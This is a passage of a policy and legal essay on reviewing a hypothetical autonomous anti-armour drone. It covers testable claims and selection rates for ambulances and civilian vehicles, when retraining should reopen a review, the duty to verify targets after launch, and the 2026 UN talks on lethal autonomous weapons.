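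A reviewer first has to state the exclusions in a form that a test could refute. "Must not attack people" could mean that the drone never selects a person as its target, or that it never attacks a vehicle with people standing near it. The four-metre rule supports only the first interpretation. The exclusion can't mean that nobody may be hurt, because armoured vehicles have crews.

The reviewer could then accept some limited claims.

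| Claim | Evidence | Assumption left over | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone never attacks outside its area or after its expiry time | Proof of the checking program, navigation tests under jamming | The position error stays within its stated limit | A buffer inside the boundary, and automatic disarming when the position is too uncertain |
| It never selects one person standing alone | Proof of the four-metre rule, tests of the length measurement | The height is right and nothing beside the person merges with them into one long shape | No use over crowds or columns of people on foot |
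| It selects fewer than 1 in 1,000 ambulances of the tested types | About 3,000 independent encounters without a wrongful selection, in the conditions of use | Local ambulances resemble the tested ones | An area away from medical routes, in the tested seasons |
| It selects fewer than 1 in 1,000 buses, lorries, tractors and excavators | The same number of encounters for each type | No other large civilian vehicle is common there | An area that civilians have left, with a recent check |
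| It breaks off within two seconds of an abort command | Timed trials with the real radio and operators | The link works and the operator is watching | Attacks only while the link is up, with one drone per operator |

Excavators are on the list because *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the example of anti-tank weapons that may strike heavy construction vehicles. A tester who thought only of cars and buses might not have filmed any excavators.

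The reviewer would have to reject several other claims. The claim "never attacks an ambulance" fails because the drone will meet kinds of ambulance that nobody tested. Some armies carry their wounded in armoured vehicles, and these belong to both the target class and the excluded class. The second recogniser may detect a large red cross on the side of such a vehicle, but the cross may be out of view from directly above. The drone also can't tell whether the crew of a stationary vehicle has surrendered or whether medics are pulling someone out of it. If armoured ambulances are in the area, the practical condition is that a person looks at each vehicle before the drone attacks it.

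Supervision helps only if the operator can recognize a wrongful target and stop the attack in time. An operator who must approve each target can refuse when the video is unclear, but if he can only abort, the attack goes ahead whenever he is distracted or the video arrives late. He may notice a stretcher in 30 seconds of clear video from one drone, but he almost certainly won't when ten drones attack at once. The reviewer should therefore ask for trials in which operators face some wrongful target selections without warning, and for the percentage they stop.

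The numbers in the table also determine how many protected vehicles the drone may safely encounter. Say the approving official accepts an average of at most 0.01 wrongful selections per mission, and let s be the highest selection rate that the tests leave open. The expected number N of protected vehicles that come into view must then satisfy

N ≤ 0.01 / s

With s at 1 in 1,000, N can be as high as 10. If 5% of the protected vehicles in the area may be of kinds absent from the tests, the reviewer must assume the drone could select all of them. That raises s to about 0.051 and lowers N to 0.2, or an average of one protected vehicle every five missions. The commander would need an area almost empty of civilian traffic, or better evidence about the unfamiliar vehicles.

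A per-mission limit on wrongful selections also isn't enough on its own. With a limit of 0.01, a thousand missions could still produce ten. The official has to decide whether that total is acceptable, separately from approving any one mission.

The file should also include an independent check of the labels on a sample of training and test pictures, since the 3,000 encounters prove little if the testers counted armoured ambulances as correct targets. It should also have a short statement for the commander that lists the known mistakes along with the intended targets, to help the commander choose an area in which to use the weapon. The statement could read, "Attacks armoured vehicles, and may also attack excavators and armoured ambulances."

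### Changes that should reopen a review

An approval based on such a table can expire for some claims and remain valid for others. Retraining the recogniser invalidates the measured selection rates. A proof about the area program still holds if engineers leave the program and its connection to the trigger unchanged, because the proof doesn't depend on what the recogniser learned.

| Change | Area and time limits | Four-metre rule | Selection rates |
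|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained recogniser | Still valid | Still valid | Test again |
| New camera | Still valid unless the drone navigates by camera | Test again | Test again |
| New theatre | Test navigation again | Test again if the terrain is steeper | Test again |
| New model version from a supplier | Still valid if the program is separate | Still valid if the program is separate | Test again |
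| Lower attack threshold | Still valid | Still valid | Test again |
| Higher attack threshold | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid as upper limits |

The two threshold rows differ because raising the threshold can only remove inputs from the target profile. Lowering it adds inputs, and some of them may be ambulances that scored just below the old threshold. The second recogniser, however, cancels attacks, so raising its threshold means it cancels fewer of them, and the testers would have to repeat their work.

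States have argued about how large a change to a weapon must be before it requires a new legal review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS referred to modifications with a "significant impact". In September 2026 the British delegate preferred "material impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects, because lawyers who review weapons already know that standard. Mozambique also suggested "material", and Ukraine insisted on keeping a separate rule for modified weapons, according to the United Nations transcript.

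Neither adjective works well for a learned recogniser, because nobody can tell whether retraining had a material impact until someone has tested the new version. Changing only the random starting numbers gave the fifty radar classifiers very different accuracy on steep images, and a developer could honestly call such a change minor. It would be safer to require new tests after any change to the learned numbers, and a new legal review if the results or the conditions of use change. Small updates would then not have to wait months for a legal opinion, and the developer could not decide alone that an update is small.

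Repeated tests need new footage, because footage that developers have used to guide retraining no longer gives independent evidence. A test body can keep its footage secret and report only whether the system passed, but after many attempts even those results let developers tune their system to the test. The body therefore needs a budget for new footage as well as people to run the trials.

A new review may be needed even when the weapon has not changed. Ambulance crews may switch to farm trailers, opponents may start using netting, or civilians may return to an area they had left. The army also has to learn about wrongful selections, so the drone must transmit or store the pictures it acted on. If the drone has met only 20 ambulances and the true rate of attacks on them is below 1 in 1,000, even one attack is very unlikely. The army should therefore suspend the approval after a single confirmed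 attack on an ambulance until someone has explained it.

An expiry date on a weapon's approval gives some protection against changes that nobody notices, because the approval ends automatically and anyone who forgets to renew it loses the use of the weapon. When a rule only requires periodic review, forgetting the review has no immediate consequence for the army. A rule that staff regularly revalidate targets did not correct the record of the school in Minab.

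### Weapons that go on learning

Moyes would prohibit weapons that keep adjusting their own recogniser in the field. Directive 3000.09 has a similar effect because it requires new testing whenever the way a system operates changes, including through machine learning, so a drone that changed after every flight would need to be retested each time.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in a January 2026 UN consultation raised both continuously updated systems and machine learning that changes a mission's parameters. The second possibility rightly worries lawyers. If a drone learns that armoured vehicles often stand near farm buildings and begins to search farmyards, it may stay inside its approved area and still encounter far more civilians than the reviewer assumed.

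Opponents change their camouflage in weeks, and a recogniser that never changes may become less accurate with every new kind of netting. This is a serious argument for letting weapons learn, but the learning can happen at a base rather than in flight. An army can collect pictures in the field, retrain the recogniser, test the new version and send it out. Retraining and testing take time, but reviewers could shorten the delay by approving a fixed update procedure in advance, with named data sources, a secret test set and a rule that any worse result on ambulances blocks the release. They would be approving the procedure before seeing the recognisers it produces, which is tolerable only if an independent body runs the test and the conditions of use stay the same.

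Even when the weights of a general-purpose model in a decision-support system are fixed, an analyst's comments in the same conversation could also shift what the model proposes over the course of a day. Starting a new conversation for each image prevents this but also removes useful context. The reviewer should test whichever arrangement the analysts will use.

### Verifying a target after launch

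Article 57 requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, but lawyers disagree about when the attacker must do this if a machine has yet to find the target. An officer who sends a missile at a particular tank can check that tank before launch. If he sends the hypothetical drone to look for armoured vehicles, he has approved a category of target, and the vehicle it will hit may not have arrived yet.

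According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete verification before launching the weapon. He argues that this is impossible for a weapon that selects its own targets, because the duty applies to the actual person or object under attack and continues until someone or something has identified it. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and singling out the individual target. An officer can decide before launch that enemy armoured vehicles are military objectives, but can't establish then that a warm shape behind a hedge an hour later is one of them.

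If Sari is right, part of the verification happens after launch. Either a person who stays in contact with the drone does it, or the drone's sensors and software do some of it. In the second case, the recogniser is one of the army's means of verification, so the selection rates in the reviewer's table become evidence about whether the army met its duty. An army that never measured how often the recogniser selects ambulances would have trouble showing that it did everything feasible to verify its targets. Sari adds that attackers must verify a target before they can judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, so an officer who can't verify fully at launch can't complete that judgement at launch either.

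The ICRC's view, taken strictly, would limit these weapons to places where everything that fits the target profile is a military objective. Older systems such as the Phalanx gun nearly meet that condition. The US Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980 to fire at incoming missiles and aircraft near ships, where there are few civilians. But an operator who had to finish verifying targets before launch could hardly ever send the drone over a road in a populated area. The two positions therefore differ most on whether the law should let a machine's identification after launch count toward verification, and much less on whether somebody needs evidence about the machine's errors.

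*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes issue with critics who say that autonomous weapons can't tell lawful from unlawful targets. It argues that the law of distinction mainly governs how armies use weapons. The law doesn't require weapons to be free of error, and it permits some attacks that will foreseeably harm civilians. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes hits construction vehicles is therefore not unlawful in itself. The commander has to consider whether such vehicles are nearby, whether a more discriminating weapon is available, and whether the expected harm is excessive.

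*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives a largely convincing account of the law, which undercuts the demand that reviewers reject every system that can select an ambulance. Its weak point is the factual assumption that a reliable anti-materiel weapon makes fairly predictable mistakes, because civilian objects that match its target profile cause them. That holds for a missile that homes in on a known kind of radio signal, but not for a learned recogniser, whose profile nobody wrote down. A commander can only take account of the mistakes that testers found, so the argument depends on evidence about civilian objects that reviewers often lack.

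The same article is more optimistic about recognising people. A soldier must surrender clearly, by raising his hands or showing a white flag, and the article maintains that machines can recognise such gestures reliably and that some existing systems already do. The law also protects the wounded whom an attacker *should* recognise as incapable of defending themselves, given the information reasonably available. Infantry in a trench can hear screams and look closely, but a helicopter crew usually can't, so the infantry must meet a higher standard.

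If the law judged a drone's users only by the information the drone gathers, it could reward an army for buying poorer sensors. A drone without a microphone or a good camera gathers less information about the wounded, so its users would face a lower standard. The article partly addresses this by requiring attackers who can't recognise incapacitated enemies to limit the weapon to attacking only people who are clearly still able to fight. But a learned system would again determine who is "clearly" able to fight by comparing a score with a threshold, and someone would have to measure its error rate on wounded people obscured by smoke, mud and blankets.

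Article 36 and the ICRC propose prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. In its working paper for the August and September talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommends restricting the remaining systems to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, rather than houses or bridges that become military objectives through use. These two rules would remove most of the exclusions that a reviewer can't test, because no system would have to tell a fighter from a civilian or decide whether a house with a gun at the window has become a lawful target.

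The hypothetical drone would be lawful under both rules, but it could still mistake an excavator for a tank, attack an armoured ambulance or kill medics beside a damaged vehicle. The rules would leave these problems to testing. Some armies also want to use learned targeting systems against infantry in open ground far from civilians, where uniforms may be recognisable. A ban on targeting people would prevent this, and its supporters would have to accept that loss in exchange for a rule that is much easier to check.

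Other states want fewer new limits. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, that autonomous weapons have large advantages, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control (United Nations, transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). States resist new checks partly because they want to move quickly. They are changing how they buy equipment in order to adopt military AI faster, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in an event listing published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Legal reviews and technical checks happen during the buying process, so shortening it leaves less time for them.

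An army under attack may lose soldiers while lawyers examine a useful weapon, but reviewers can answer quickly if they approve only the uses that the evidence supports. With little more than a proof of the area limit and a few hundred encounters, they might approve the drone for 20 minutes over a stretch of front that civilians left months ago. The army could then widen the conditions as test results come in. It can't quickly get good evidence for use in a town, because someone first has to collect footage of ambulances.

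### What states agreed in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts finished three years of work in September 2026. Its report contains elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told states that these include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures on risk reduction and accountability.

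The description would cover the invented drone. Hours before adoption, the chair explained that a weapon counts because of what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. The text makes an exception when people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the exception doesn't apply if people choose a category and the system decides which members to attack.

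States had spent much of the week discussing what evidence such weapons should need. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine wanted the draft paragraph on testing to refer to realistic simulations, and Ukraine's delegate argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods may establish how a system performs. The ICRC proposed wording on representativeness, which Mexico was willing to accept. That wording addresses the central weakness of many tests, which is that even a large sample of ambulances shows little about how a system will treat ambulances unlike those in the sample.

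The draft also called for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Australia, Singapore and Britain wanted to soften this with "adequately" or "sufficiently". Britain's delegate said traceability means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. With such records, an investigator could discover that somebody had labelled rescue workers as militants, which they could not learn from the finished model.

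The adopted text lost all four terms. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it also lost references to design and development and to ethical considerations, after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes. The loss of "design and development" matters for exclusions because developers settle the labels, training pictures and list of classes long before a commander receives the weapon. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it keeps human control and judgement and restricts systems that can't comply with the law.

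Legal reviews stayed in the text, but their legal force was disputed. In March, *Box IV* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, had asked states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the draft, because the group wanted the text negotiated into a legally binding instrument. The version under discussion in the final hours used the word "must". Türkiye then stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews only according to its own existing obligations, which for Türkiye don't include Additional Protocol I. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

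None of these accounts describes a duty to measure wrongful selections, set a maximum rate for them or disclose the results. The closest is a requirement in the chair's summary that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. One army could read this as requiring failure rates for ambulances in snow and at dusk, while another could meet it with a manual and a training course. Türkiye's objection to sharing data wouldn't prevent a stricter rule, because an army can report how many ambulances a system was tested on and how many it wrongly selected without sharing its training images.

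The question then went to the Seventh Review Conference, on 16–20 November, of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks take place. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. Because the parties decide by consensus, a majority was not enough. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes advocacy groups' complaints of obstruction, mainly by Russia.

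Early on 21 November the states agreed that the expert group should "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a way to measure predictability, but the terms that might have led to one had dropped out of the text in September. The new mandate gives states until 2028 to restore those terms, if no party objects.
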